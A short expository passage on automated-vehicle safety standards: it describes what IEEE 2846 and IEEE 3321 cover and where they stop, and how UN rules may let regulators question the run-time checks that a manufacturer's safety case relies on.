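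IEEE 2846 is closer to the content of a driving certificate. According to its working group, the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider when they build safety models. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing values for these assumptions. Designers could use both to justify the motion limits in a reachability check. But IEEE 2846 does not cover perception errors, and the working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

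The UN rules could still let regulators see some of the details that manufacturers don't publish. If a manufacturer's safety case relies on a run-time check, the authority reviewing the case can ask what evidence the check uses and which parts of the check are learned.
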